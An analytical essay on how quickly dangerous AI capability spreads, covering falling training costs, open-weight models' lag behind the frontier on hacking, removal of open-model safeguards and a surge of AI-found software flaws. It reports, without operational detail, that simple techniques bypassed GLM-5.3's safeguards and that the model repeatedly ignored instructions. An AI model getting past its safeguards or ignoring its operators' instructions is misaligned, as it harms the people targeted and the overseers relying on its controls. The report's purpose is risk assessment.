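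Researchers conclude that large developers have gained far more from algorithmic progress than small ones, whose algorithmic gains have been closer in size to the gains from better chips. They also warn against assuming that past rates will continue. The same series of modern models improves by about 63% a year when compared with LSTMs but doesn't improve when compared with ordinary transformers, because the growing advantage comes from the switch from LSTMs to transformers, which developers have already made.

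Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, reports a similar pattern. On a small version of GPT-2, three improvements that work at any scale cut the compute needed by a combined factor of about 3.5. Improvements that need a large scale can cut it by a factor of 10 to 50 or more. The Chinese company DeepSeek relied mainly on these large-scale improvements for DeepSeek-V3, whose final training run took 2.8 million chip-hours. Meta's largest LLaMA 3.1 model took about 31 million, on more powerful chips.

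How much this slows the fall to a single chip depends mainly on future improvements, because the savings that already exist should mostly work at that scale. A year's work on the chip in the example is about a quarter of the 2023 compute budget that Gundlach and colleagues used, and hundreds of thousands of times more than their smallest runs. If the next big improvement saves compute only above 10^25 FLOP, it will help the leaders and do little for somebody with 10^21. The experiments by Gundlach and colleagues cannot show whether this will happen, since the largest transformers they trained had only 29 million parameters, and they considered no innovations from after 2023.

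Josephson also concludes that discovering the most valuable improvements takes a lot of compute. This matters less for diffusion, because a newcomer does not have to rediscover what others have published. He expects export controls on chips to slow such discoveries, which would hold back a developer trying to lead more than one willing to reach the same capability several years later.

A follower also needs data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained models with every combination of the public training recipes and datasets from 2019 to 2025. At a budget of 10^19 FLOP, better data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12, and better recipes by only 3.7. If the two effects multiply, the total reduction is about 44-fold over six years, or less than 2-fold a year. This is slow, but the test covered only pretraining at a small scale.

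In that experiment, anyone could download the improved data. If the leading companies keep their best data private, a newcomer will benefit less than the estimates for leading models suggest. Newcomers may also lack the necessary skill. Pilz and colleagues note that large training runs are difficult engineering projects and that having the chips does not guarantee a powerful model. Both obstacles would probably delay a lone individual longer than they would delay a well-funded company or a government.

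### The acceleration of 2026

All the estimates above use data from 2025 or earlier, and there are signs that progress has since sped up. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published a record of how well the company's models predict text after pretraining, and proposed this measure as a shared gauge of progress that developers could use when setting safety standards (Pachocki, *Perplexity and Intelligence*, 2026).

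The measure is pretraining loss, also known as log-perplexity. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains that one gives the model some text and looks up the probability it assigned to each actual next word or word fragment. The loss is the average of the negative logarithms of those probabilities, so a lower number means better predictions. OpenAI measured the loss on a fixed sample of its own computer code.

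Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the figures for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. From 2022 until February 2026 the loss fell by about 0.022 a year, and since then it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast. The probability the model typically assigns to the correct next word used to grow by about 2% a year and now grows by about 17%.

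The new rate may not last. A less dramatic explanation, from gw (2026) in the LessWrong forum post *gw's Shortform*, is that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research and extra compute at once. gw treats this as the default until another explanation proves better, not as established. There is also a small chance that the change is not real. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports a concern that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. He doubts it, but adds that OpenAI admits its sample of text was small.

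Even if loss really were falling faster, and continued to do so, that would not show that a fixed capability is getting cheaper any faster. OpenAI's chart shows each model's date but omits its training compute, which Raschka says he would still love to see. If a company lowers its loss by spending ten times as much on compute, last year's model is no cheaper to match. Measuring a fall in cost requires knowing how much compute each year's methods need to reach the same loss.

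Loss also leaves out post-training. Kaplan (2026), who published Anthropic's own loss curve in reply in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that the curve does not depend on reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn skills such as solving science problems and writing code. Loss can miss large gains in capability as a result. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index (Lorica, 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*). Mowshowitz notes that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. A given capability could therefore have become much cheaper in years when loss barely moved.

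What the recent figures imply for premise 2 depends mainly on what caused them. If OpenAI found better methods, costs will fall faster for everyone once those methods leak or others rediscover them, but not if it mostly used more chips. Lorica adds that Pachocki thinks AI could help bring a burst of advances in training algorithms as early as 2027, in which case rates of cost decline based on past human research could be too low.

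### Letting someone else pay for the training

So far the newcomer has trained a model from scratch. There are cheaper ways to get one if somebody else has already built it.

A developer can also cut costs through distillation, which means collecting a stronger model's answers and training a new model to imitate them. The developer gets some of the benefit of the stronger model's training without paying for it. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their estimates because the compute used to train the stronger model would not appear in the new model's total. That is the right choice for measuring algorithms, but their figure of 6 may therefore understate how fast costs fall for a newcomer that can learn from a stronger model. Distillation helps followers more than leaders, because someone has to build the stronger model first. A company can refuse to serve customers it suspects of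 distilling its model, but not once it has published the weights.

Spreading training over many small sites also lowers the barrier. It doesn't reduce the total compute needed, and may increase it, but nobody needs to own a huge data centre. In the example above, 10^26 FLOP is a year's work for about 32,000 consumer chips, so 32,000 people with one chip each could in principle train the model together in a year. But the chips have to keep exchanging updates, and ordinary internet connections are far slower than the cables inside a data centre. Barnett treats better distributed training methods as one of the main ways someone could train a dangerous model on clusters too small for governments to monitor.

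Copying a trained model's weights is by far the cheapest way to obtain its capabilities. Barnett writes that a leading model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Training has to process an enormous body of text, adjust the weights, and finish within months to be useful. Running the model only requires processing the text of the task at hand, without changing the weights. The chips need enough memory to hold the model, and extra chips mainly let it serve more users or answer faster.

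Once a developer or a thief publishes a model's weights, the cost of training that model no longer keeps anyone out. A terabyte of weights takes a little over two hours to send over a one-gigabit connection, so the 9.4 years in the table shrink to the time it takes to download the file and find the chips to run it. Barnett points out that even a government that had deleted every copy of a dangerous model might be unable to prove it to others.

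Someone with a few chips can still run only a few copies of a released model. An attack that required thousands of copies working together would need something closer to a data centre, so a release does not make a small group as capable as a large company. But once a model is released, the group no longer has to wait for the cost of training it to fall 32,000-fold, which was the hard part of premise 2.

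### Old models can become more capable

Cheap capability is not necessarily dangerous. An image classifier that costs $5 to train is no more of a threat than one that costs $1,000, and the same may be true of many language models that now seem impressive. Premise 2 supports the argument only if premise 1 is true of the capability level that gets cheap.

A model's abilities can improve after release. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways to get more out of a model without changing its weights, such as letting it reason for longer, or having it try a problem many times and combining the answers. In one experiment, a technique of this sort raised a Qwen model with about four billion parameters to the level of OpenAI's much stronger o3-mini. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Google's Gemini 3, generally the better model, on several prominent benchmarks by generating 1.5 to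 2.5 times as much text.

People can also build a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools and organises its work. Google DeepMind's Big Sleep, which connects a language model to a code browser and a debugger, was the first such agent to find a previously unknown security flaw in software. In autumn 2025 a Chinese state-sponsored group built an elaborate scaffold around Anthropic's Claude Code. Restricted data may also help. Goemans and colleagues cite research in which specialised datasets improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in pretraining compute would have, though few actors hold such data.

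A developer who tests a model before publishing it can anticipate only some of these gains. If someone later invents a better scaffold, every existing copy becomes more capable without any new training. The extra reasoning takes more chips for each answer, and Goemans and colleagues say it can make up for less training only within limits. Scaffolds take expertise to design, but once someone publishes a good one, others can copy it as easily as they copied the weights.

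## Open-weight models in 2025 and 2026: how far behind, how safeguarded, how harmful

The frontier lag is the time between the best closed model (one whose developer keeps the weights private) reaching a capability and an open-weight model matching it. A newcomer's wait for published weights depends on this lag. Several groups measured it in 2026, and most of their estimates are between two and seven months.

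The same period gives some evidence about the other premises. By autumn 2026, anyone could download a model that was good at breaking into computers, so people could begin to see how well its safeguards held and how much damage followed.

### How far behind open models are

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, measures how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier on hacking tasks. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated the lag at 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

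The lower end of that range comes from 70 short tasks, which include finding flaws in programs and breaking cryptography. They range from tasks a technically minded beginner could solve to ones that require an expert with ten or more years of experience. Each model had five attempts at every task. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

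The upper end comes from simulated company networks, which the models had to break into on their own. One has about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete its 32 steps. On average over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which came out almost seven months earlier. DeepSeek's model did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not at the frontier in hacking, so on this test the range applies only to the best open model. AISI puts less weight on the network results because it has fewer networks than tasks, and because a model that gets stuck may lack hacking skill or may have lost track of a long plan. The networks also have no active defenders.

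CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested GLM-5.2 separately and also found it similar to Opus 4.6. GLM-5.2 was still well behind the strongest closed American models. Some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen came in April 2026, with Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. AISI cautioned that its July result did not show whether open models would repeat those jumps as quickly.

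By October, Z.ai had released a stronger model, GLM-5.3. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, ranked it first among open models on Epoch AI's Cyber ECI, an index of hacking ability, at the level closed models had reached 6 to 7 months earlier. Epoch and AISI may measure the lag differently, so this doesn't necessarily mean the gap had stopped narrowing. AISI counts the time between the two models' releases. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in Epoch's newsletter *The Epoch Brief*, compare the best open model at the time of writing with the closed models of 6 to 7 months earlier. GLM-5.3 was about two months old by then, so the lag counted from its August launch might be 4 or 5 months, which is within AISI's range.

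*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag both at release and at a later date. It uses the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which scores general ability on a scale that stays comparable over time. For each open model, it counts the days since a publicly available closed model first matched or exceeded its score. The Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026, and 93 days behind on 3 December. Kimi itself had not changed, but an open leader falls another day behind every day until a better open model replaces it. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind on 3 December.

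These figures are lower partly because they cover general ability and partly because Kimi K3.1 Pro is newer than GLM-5.3. Kimi K3.1 Pro may also have narrowed the gap in hacking, since early benchmark results suggested it might be better at it than GLM-5.3. Raschka counts only models that the public could use, and he notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. The time between a capability first appearing in a lab and appearing in an open model is therefore probably longer than any of these estimates.

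How far open-weight models appear to lag can depend heavily on the test. When Z.ai launched GLM-5.3, it reported a score of 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known security flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that this beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which would mean no lag at all. But when the security firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 multi-stage attacks, the model completed only three of them at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). That was still the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model.

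The trend in the lag is even less certain than its size. In June 2026, Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, drew a line through the lags on another Artificial Analysis index and found that it would reach zero around 3 December 2026. He did not take the forecast seriously, and Raschka measured a gap of 93 days on that date. When Dborin repeated the exercise on 18 benchmarks, the average lag stayed flat at just under five months. Raschka's figures show no steady decline either, with 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 for Kimi K3. The narrowing AISI found, from 6–10 months to 4–7, may be real, but it is based on a few models and one kind of ability.

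Comparisons over longer periods are also difficult because old tests become too easy to separate the models. For Meta's Llama 2 (2023), the first open model to approach the frontier, SemiAnalysis used four benchmarks that helped define the frontier at the time. Some consisted of simple multiple-choice questions.

A lag in months also does not say how much better the closed models are. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) offers a way to convert one into the other, using METR's data on the length of the tasks that models can complete, where length means the time a skilled person would take. If the task length for closed models doubles at a steady rate, then

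closed models' task length ÷ open models' task length = 2^(lag ÷ doubling time)

Mozilla estimates that open-weight models lag closed models by about 4.4 months, and that the length of tasks closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months. Closed models can therefore handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as open-weight models can. If progress became twice as fast and the lag stayed the same, that ratio would rise to about 3. The lag matters most to premise 2, which is about when others get a capability. The ratio matters more to premise 4, because defenders who rely on having better AI need a large enough advantage.

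| Source | What the models did | Open model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | 70 short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI | Attacks on simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Barry | Cyber index | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| Mozilla | Long tasks | Open models in general | About 4.4 months |
| Raschka | General index | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release, 93 on 3 December |
| Raschka | General index | Amazon Ergo | 175 days at release, 177 on 3 December |

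Open models are also cheaper to run. AISI compared pairs of models on tasks that both always solved, using the developers' advertised prices. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. In the second pair, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. An actor who waits half a year may therefore get the same capability for between two-fifths and a fiftieth of the price, without paying to train a model.

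For hacking and general ability, then, premise 2 is true over months rather than decades. Falling costs are only part of the reason. The lag is also short because a handful of well-funded companies train models near the frontier and then publish the weights. They could restrict access instead, as Z.ai did at first with GLM-5.3, which only selected security partners could use, in controlled environments. If these companies stopped publishing weights, everyone else would again have to wait for training to become affordable. The measurements also provide little evidence about biology, and AISI warns against using its tests to draw conclusions about any capability other than hacking.

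### Whether safety travels with capability

A developer who publishes weights can no longer monitor every copy, screen its requests or ban its users. The main remaining safeguard is the model's training to refuse harmful requests, which AISI says is often easy to reverse.

OpenAI assumed this when it assessed gpt-oss, the open-weight model it released in August 2025. For its paper *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, researchers tried to make gpt-oss as dangerous as they could, to estimate what a capable attacker might get out of it. They trained one version on biological tasks related to creating threats and let it browse the web. They trained another to solve hacking challenges as a coding agent. Then they compared both with other open and closed models.

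Even after this training, gpt-oss did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below "High", the capability level at which its safety framework calls for stronger precautions. Gpt-oss might have slightly increased the biological capabilities available from open models, but it did not advance the frontier by much. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

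This was a sensible way to test an open model, because it didn't depend on safeguards that users could remove. But the result was reassuring because the model was too weak to do much harm, and it stays reassuring only while open models remain that weak. Comparing the model with existing open models also measures only the risk that one release adds. If each new model is slightly more dangerous than the last, every developer can truthfully say that its release changed little, even as the total change becomes large. And attackers' methods keep improving after the test, for the same reasons that old models can become more capable.

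A year later, open models were much closer to dangerous ones. Anthropic describes Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, as the first model that could build sophisticated attacks on software from start to finish without help. Anthropic at first gave access only to selected defenders. About five months after the announcement, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), written for Anthropic, reported that GLM-5.3 had strong abilities of the same kind. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time but never worked on safeguarded Claude models.

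Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so it has an interest in that comparison, but outside evidence supports its finding about GLM-5.3. When researchers at Epoch AI had the model attack web browsers, no provider's safeguards intervened, including Z.ai's. AISI likewise reports that safeguards hardly impeded its tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. It is less clear how much of the difference comes from Z.ai taking less care. Anthropic can add protections around its model that no publisher of weights could impose on every copy, so a more careful company in Z.ai's position might have done better but still not come close to Claude's result.

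Irregular also found that GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions, which is closer to misalignment than to misuse. A fix in Z.ai's next model would not change the copies people already have.

AISI thinks that several measures could meaningfully reduce the risk of users modifying a model to remove its safeguards, especially in combination, but that no current approach guarantees safety. One option is to keep dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns what a later user might try to recover. This seems more promising for biology, where an attacker needs specialised knowledge, than for hacking, which uses the same skills as ordinary programming. A model that can search the web may still find some of what was left out of its training.

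Imperfect safeguards would still be worth having because, in the model of non-compliance, they would stop some careless users and many hostile but unskilled ones, which lowers the number of effective non-compliers. They would do least against skilled and determined attackers, who probably account for much of the danger. Open models also need a high compliance share among users as well as developers, because each person who holds a copy makes a separate choice, whereas one company's compliance covers all users of a closed model.

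### The flood of software flaws

Hacking is the area where a dangerous capability has clearly reached open models, so it is the best place to look for harm. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes an Epoch experiment that used the open model GLM-5.3 to attack Firefox, a browser with about 200 million users. Mozilla, which develops Firefox, publishes the code for security fixes some time before users receive the update, and the model used that code to find the flaws in the current version. It produced working attacks on all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October 2026. Once a victim opened a web page, the attacker could read files on the victim's computer.

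Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing and took less than two days. The researchers spent more than $100,000 in total, mostly to build a realistic test environment and run early trials, so a first-time attacker could not count on paying only $1,000. They spent a similar amount on Google's Chrome and never succeeded. They make no claim about whether open models help attackers more than defenders overall.

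Meanwhile, the number of publicly known flaws was rising fast. Security researchers give each newly disclosed flaw a number in a public catalogue, the CVE list. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *100.000 CVEs* that the security firm VulnCheck counted 100,222 new entries for 2026 by 13 November, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025 by another tracker's count. VulnCheck's Josh Bressers attributes most of what the firm is seeing to people searching for flaws with AI. The rise was steepest in the autumn. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard, shows 57,883 entries for the first eight months, which leaves roughly 42,000 for the next ten and a half weeks, more than twice the earlier weekly rate.

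Disclosure mostly reveals flaws that were already in the software, and it is often the first step toward repairing them. Some of the increase is also administrative, because more organisations are now allowed to issue CVE numbers. The share of flaws that attackers actually use is more relevant, and VulnCheck says it has stayed near 1.4%. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reports that in the first half of the year, attackers had used 14 of the 1,061 flaws known to have been found with AI, or 1.3%. VulnCheck's Patrick Garrity concludes that AI is, for now, more likely to help defenders strengthen software than to help attackers find flaws first.

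Even if the share of flaws that attackers use stays at 1.4%, the number they use doubles when the total doubles, from about 670 to about 1,400. *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that Google found almost 100% growth in exploitation, which seems to fit this pattern. VulnCheck's data for the first half of the year look better, because attackers began using roughly 200 flaws within a month of publication, about the same as before, even though the total had grown.

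The percentage itself may also be unreliable. Zero Day Clock does not divide exploited flaws by published ones, because the growing number of organisations that issue CVE numbers affects only the count of published flaws. Many of the autumn flaws are very new, and in the first half of 2026 the median time between a flaw's publication and its appearance in VulnCheck's list of exploited flaws was 80 days. If that still holds, the share for 2026 could rise as attackers exploit more of the recent flaws. But it may not rise much, because Pogorelec (2026), in *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*, reports the security firm Rapid7's finding that 71% of exploitation starts within that time.

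Official lists of exploited software flaws can miss attacks. In November 2026, VulnCheck set up decoy computers running OpenEMR, free health-records software that its developers estimate serves more than 200 million patients. Baines (2026) reports in *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* that attackers began using five newly disclosed flaws against the decoys within 24 hours of the flaws receiving CVE numbers. The decoys recorded more than 1,000 attacks in 23 days, yet none of the five flaws was on the US government's list of exploited flaws. The attacks came from only 12 internet addresses, so there may have been few attackers.

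Even a perfect count of exploited flaws would be a poor measure of damage, because attackers may use one flaw against a single company and another against millions of people. *What exploited vulnerabilities have in common* (Tsarfaty and Begam, 2026), a Microsoft analysis, finds that real attacks concentrate on a small set of high-impact flaws.

### Lambert's second thoughts

In April, many people warned that Mythos Preview would be disastrous in the wrong hands. In early autumn, Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes often about open models, argued that GLM-5.3 had reached Mythos Preview's level, that its weights had been public for more than a month, and that little had visibly changed. He concluded that if Anthropic had accidentally released the weights of Mythos in April, there would have been more security incidents but the world would have been "more or less fine".

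People in the industry gave the name Black October to the run of disclosures that followed, which revealed critical flaws in widely used software, including one nicknamed PHP2Shell and another in the coding platform GitLab. At the end of the month, the cryptocurrency exchange Binance paused withdrawals after a suspected theft of billions. Lambert (2026) revisits his claim in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* He largely stands by it but says he is nervous, and notes that he is not a security expert. He now doubts that "fine" is the right word for an expensive, forced change in how the industry maintains software, though he still expects people to muddle through.

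His reasons are fairly strong. Finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. To exploit the Firefox flaw, for instance, a criminal also has to get people to visit a particular web page. He took reports that emergency security teams were under strain as a sign that the system was working. Cryptocurrency companies had suffered large thefts long before AI could hack, so the Binance case is weak evidence of anything new.

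But the claim about April does not follow from what happened in September. By the time GLM-5.3 was released, defenders with access to Mythos had spent months looking for flaws and had found more than 10,000 in critical software. An open release in April would have given attackers the same tool on the first day. The weeks after GLM-5.3 may have been quiet partly because defenders had a head start, which they would not have had in Lambert's scenario.

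Attackers' habits may also explain some of the calm. Sanabria (2026), in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, writes that criminals already use AI to improve deceptive emails, copy websites and carry out parts of attacks. As of September, he had not seen an increase in attacks on previously unknown flaws. He guesses that old, unrepaired flaws still earn criminals enough money. That could change quickly if AI systems became able to carry out whole attacks, and there are early signs that some groups are trying to make this happen. In August, researchers at the security company Dream reported that someone had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government.

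### From diffusion to catastrophe

None of these incidents comes close to the catastrophe in premise 1. Most involved money or information, and the institutions that usually handle such incidents were still handling them. Access to a strong hacking model has spread from a few trusted organisations to anyone who can rent the chips, but so far the result looks like more of the same kinds of problems.

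*A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center in October 2026, considers how an AI-enabled cyber, biological or chemical attack might come about. In a pre-mortem, people imagine that a disaster has already happened and work backwards to its causes. The causes here are mistakes by AI developers, companies that distribute models, and governments. The paper ends with two hypothetical scenarios and nine falsifiable predictions about how the first such attack may occur. The predictions are useful for prevention and can be checked if an attack happens, but they aren't evidence that one is likely. Even a major terrorist attack could fall far short of a catastrophe from which humanity never recovers.

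The absence of a catastrophe so far is also weak evidence of safety. If the spread of models like GLM-5.3 had created a 50% chance of catastrophe per year, the chance of getting through the first three months unharmed would still be about 84%. Someone who initially thought a 50% yearly risk and no risk were equally likely should still give the 50% risk a probability of about 46% after three months without a catastrophe. Smaller incidents are more informative because there are more of them. If widespread access to hacking models were going to bring down hospitals and power grids, we would expect a rising number of partial successes first. Several years of data without them would be a good reason to lower p, the risk from each non-complier.

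Even if p is low for today's models, it might be higher for stronger ones. GLM-5.3 completed three of Irregular's 13 attacks, on targets built for testing, and nobody has shown that any open model could defeat one determined government, let alone every government. If the dangerous level of capability in premise 1 is well above what today's open models can do, the danger people feared from Mythos may instead come from a later system. The record of 2025 and 2026 suggests that an open-weight model would match that system within about a year, if companies keep publishing weights as they do now.

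## Whether an early lead protects against later, cheaper systems

By the time an open-weight model can do something dangerous, the leading companies have usually had the same ability for months and have moved on to stronger models. Premise 4 is that, despite this lead, safe systems built earlier will not stop careless or hostile actors who have later, cheaper ones. If the premise is false, dangerous capability could become very cheap without every developer having to be safe.

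### How falling costs help the leader too

Pilz and colleagues express the relation between spending and capability as

performance = f(investment, time)

where f rises over time for every level of investment. The access effect (the same performance for less money) and the performance effect (more performance for the same money) both come from this rise. An advance that lets a small company copy last year's best model therefore also lets the largest company build a better one.

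A company with a huge training budget would reach a dangerous capability before a smaller company, and the smaller company would reach it before an individual. By the time the smaller company got there, the leader would already have a second, more dangerous capability, and it would have advanced further by the time the individual could afford the first. Heim and Pilz, in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, call the time before others catch up the "critical period". During this period, the leader can test its model, warn governments and build defences, for instance by finding software flaws before weaker models can exploit them.

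The faster costs fall, the shorter this period is, even if the leader keeps the same lead in spending. Better AI may also speed up the defensive work, but probably not the parts that depend on a hospital approving an update or a factory making air filters.

The basic model assumes that budgets stay constant, that everyone benefits equally from new methods, and that nobody obtains a model that someone else trained. In practice, AI companies' investment rose thirtyfold between 2013 and 2021, and leading developers have become more secretive. OpenAI published details of GPT-2's design, data and algorithms in 2019 but almost none for GPT-4 in 2023. Both trends lengthen the lead. Published or stolen weights greatly shorten it, and they are the main reason that open-weight models in 2026 were months rather than years behind.

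The biggest spenders usually reach a capability first, but specialised models can be an exception. Pilz and colleagues note that AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, took only about 10^20 FLOP to train, a thousandth of what GPT-3 needed. The consumer chip in the earlier example could perform that many operations in 12 days. If a specialised biological model trained with that little compute were dangerous, a university laboratory could build it before any large AI company considered doing so.

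### Whether cheap models catch up

The performance effect helps defenders only while extra performance is useful. Programs that read handwritten digits have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so a company that spends heavily on a better one gains almost no advantage over a student with a laptop.

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that language models are heading the same way. They use an estimated relation between loss, the measure of how badly a model predicts text, and C, its training compute adjusted for better methods:

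loss = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

No amount of compute gets the loss below 1.7, and each further reduction costs more than the last. Suppose that two developers start with $1,000 each. One spends $1,000 on every new model, while the other multiplies its budget by about 3.6 each year. Both benefit from chips that improve 1.4-fold a year and methods that improve 2.8-fold. The equation then gives these gaps:

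| Years | Leader's budget | Other developer's budget | Gap in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3,600 | $1,000 | 0.12 |
| 3 | $45,000 | $1,000 | 0.20 |
| 5 | $580,000 | $1,000 | 0.18 |
| 10 | $340 million | $1,000 | 0.09 |
| 15 | $195 billion | $1,000 | 0.03 |

The gap peaks after a little over three years and then shrinks, no matter how fast the leader's spending grows. Gundlach and colleagues call the years of large advantage a "governance window", in which regulators can concentrate on a few organisations and those organisations can learn to handle powerful models before everyone has them. They add that this window lets small groups accumulate power.

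Their evidence from real models is mixed. When they compared the best models overall with the best in a fixed price range, the gap on a test of academic knowledge had narrowed remarkably. When they instead grouped models by size, a rough stand-in for training compute, the gap seemed constant or even growing.

A small gap in loss may also come with a large gap in ability. GPT-4o and o3, for example, had roughly the same loss but very different capability scores. Gundlach and colleagues are unsure whether their result holds for models that learn by reinforcement or from data they generate themselves, since such models can go beyond imitating human text. They also mention that in contests, a slightly better player may win nearly every time.

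*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same group, clarifies the disagreement by showing that whether cheap models catch up depends on what one measures. It calls a measure "meek" if the gap between two developers eventually vanishes even though one's compute grows exponentially faster, and "mighty" if it does not. Any measure with a maximum is meek. A measure without a maximum, given a mild condition on how smoothly it grows, is meek only if it grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. Squaring the compute, from 10^20 to 10^40 FLOP, increases that double logarithm by only about 0.7.

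For example, suppose that a cheap model makes a mistake on 1% of steps and the best model on 0.1%, and that a single mistake ruins a task. On a ten-step task, the cheap model succeeds about 90% of the time and the best model about 99%. If both error rates fall tenfold, the success rates rise to about 99% and 99.9%, and the gap shrinks from about nine percentage points to about one. But the gap in the length of task they can complete half the time grows tenfold, because the cheap model's limit rises from 69 steps to 693 and the best model's from 693 to about 6,930.

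An attacker who needs only ten steps will soon do nearly as well with the cheap model. Fogelson and colleagues think the same is true of some dangerous capabilities, such as guiding a novice through the key steps of making a weapon, because most of the harm becomes possible once a model crosses a fixed threshold. Others may have no upper limit, such as how many targets an attacker can handle and how well the attacker adapts to an active defender.

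A budget smartphone can now beat any human chess champion, so a stronger engine adds nothing against people. But the smartphone would still lose to the best engine. Similarly, convergence is most dangerous where the target has only human defenders, or none. If a stronger AI is helping the defence, it may not matter much that the attacker's model would have been the best in the world a few years earlier. Pilz and colleagues point out that even where performance has hit a ceiling, the leaders can run far more copies.

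### Shulman's reply

Carl Shulman, a researcher who has long written about advanced AI, told Barten in a comment under *AI Regulation May Be More Important Than AI Alignment For Existential Safety* that aligned AI could outgrow any latecomer. His argument directly disputes premise 4, and it relies on accumulated wealth rather than a better model.

Shulman assumes that people can align AI well enough to trust it with research, industry and security. Such AI could advance technology as far as it can go and build an enormous industrial base from unclaimed resources in space. A misaligned system built later might catch up in technology, but it would own almost nothing and so would lack the factories to turn its knowledge into weapons.

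He argues that physical barriers, detection and sterilisation would block biological weapons completely. A very rich defender could probably find any software flaw that a poor attacker could, and could also build extremely secure systems. It could have millions of drones and interceptors for each incoming nuclear weapon. People could also move far away in space or keep backups of their minds.

Some technology might still let one small actor destroy a far richer civilisation. Shulman's example is vacuum collapse, a hypothetical event in which empty space falls into a more stable state, destroying everything in the affected region. He expects the richer civilisation to discover any such technology first. That civilisation could then negotiate a treaty against it, or safely enforce a ban if negotiations failed.

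If all this is right, p, the yearly chance that any one non-complier causes the catastrophe, is close to zero for nearly every technology, and the number of non-compliers hardly matters. For the exceptions, Shulman accepts half of the argument's conclusion, that some power must be able to stop people who break the rule. He differs from Yudkowsky mainly about when this power has to act. Yudkowsky wants the first aligned AGI to stop everyone else at once, whereas Shulman thinks almost the only reason people would need a ban after AGI is that they had failed to align it well enough to let it expand.

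His claim about exceptions is plausible, since a civilisation with millions of times more researchers should usually make discoveries first, but it is less convincing as a guarantee. A commenter on *Six thoughts on AI safety* argues that anyone who claims that aligned AIs could defend against every dangerous technology faces a very high burden of proof. Discovering a technology first would also not be enough if one person with modest equipment could use it. Enforcing the ban would then require watching everyone who might do so, and a strong defence was supposed to make such universal control unnecessary.

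### Whether people would let the defenders grow

Barten replied that aligned AI has to be aligned with somebody, and that those people may not want it to build an industrial empire in space. He expects them to be frightened as something so powerful and alien develops, even if technology companies insist it shares their values. Most would want to limit its power. An AI that did what people wanted would have to respect that, and persuading the public could take a long time under any remotely democratic plan.

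He also doubts that the abilities will arrive in the right order, because an AI might become able to take over the world before any AI can build a large industrial base in space. Another, more pessimistic commenter suspects that AI could remain for a long time, perhaps forever, smart enough to kill everyone but not to save them.

Shulman answered that AI that can expand industry so quickly could also give one country the power to disarm its nuclear rivals safely, unless they match its growth or stop it. Governments would then have to choose between expanding quickly themselves and trusting or verifying a deal to hold back. Without a deal, he wrote, every option would look "scary and abrupt".

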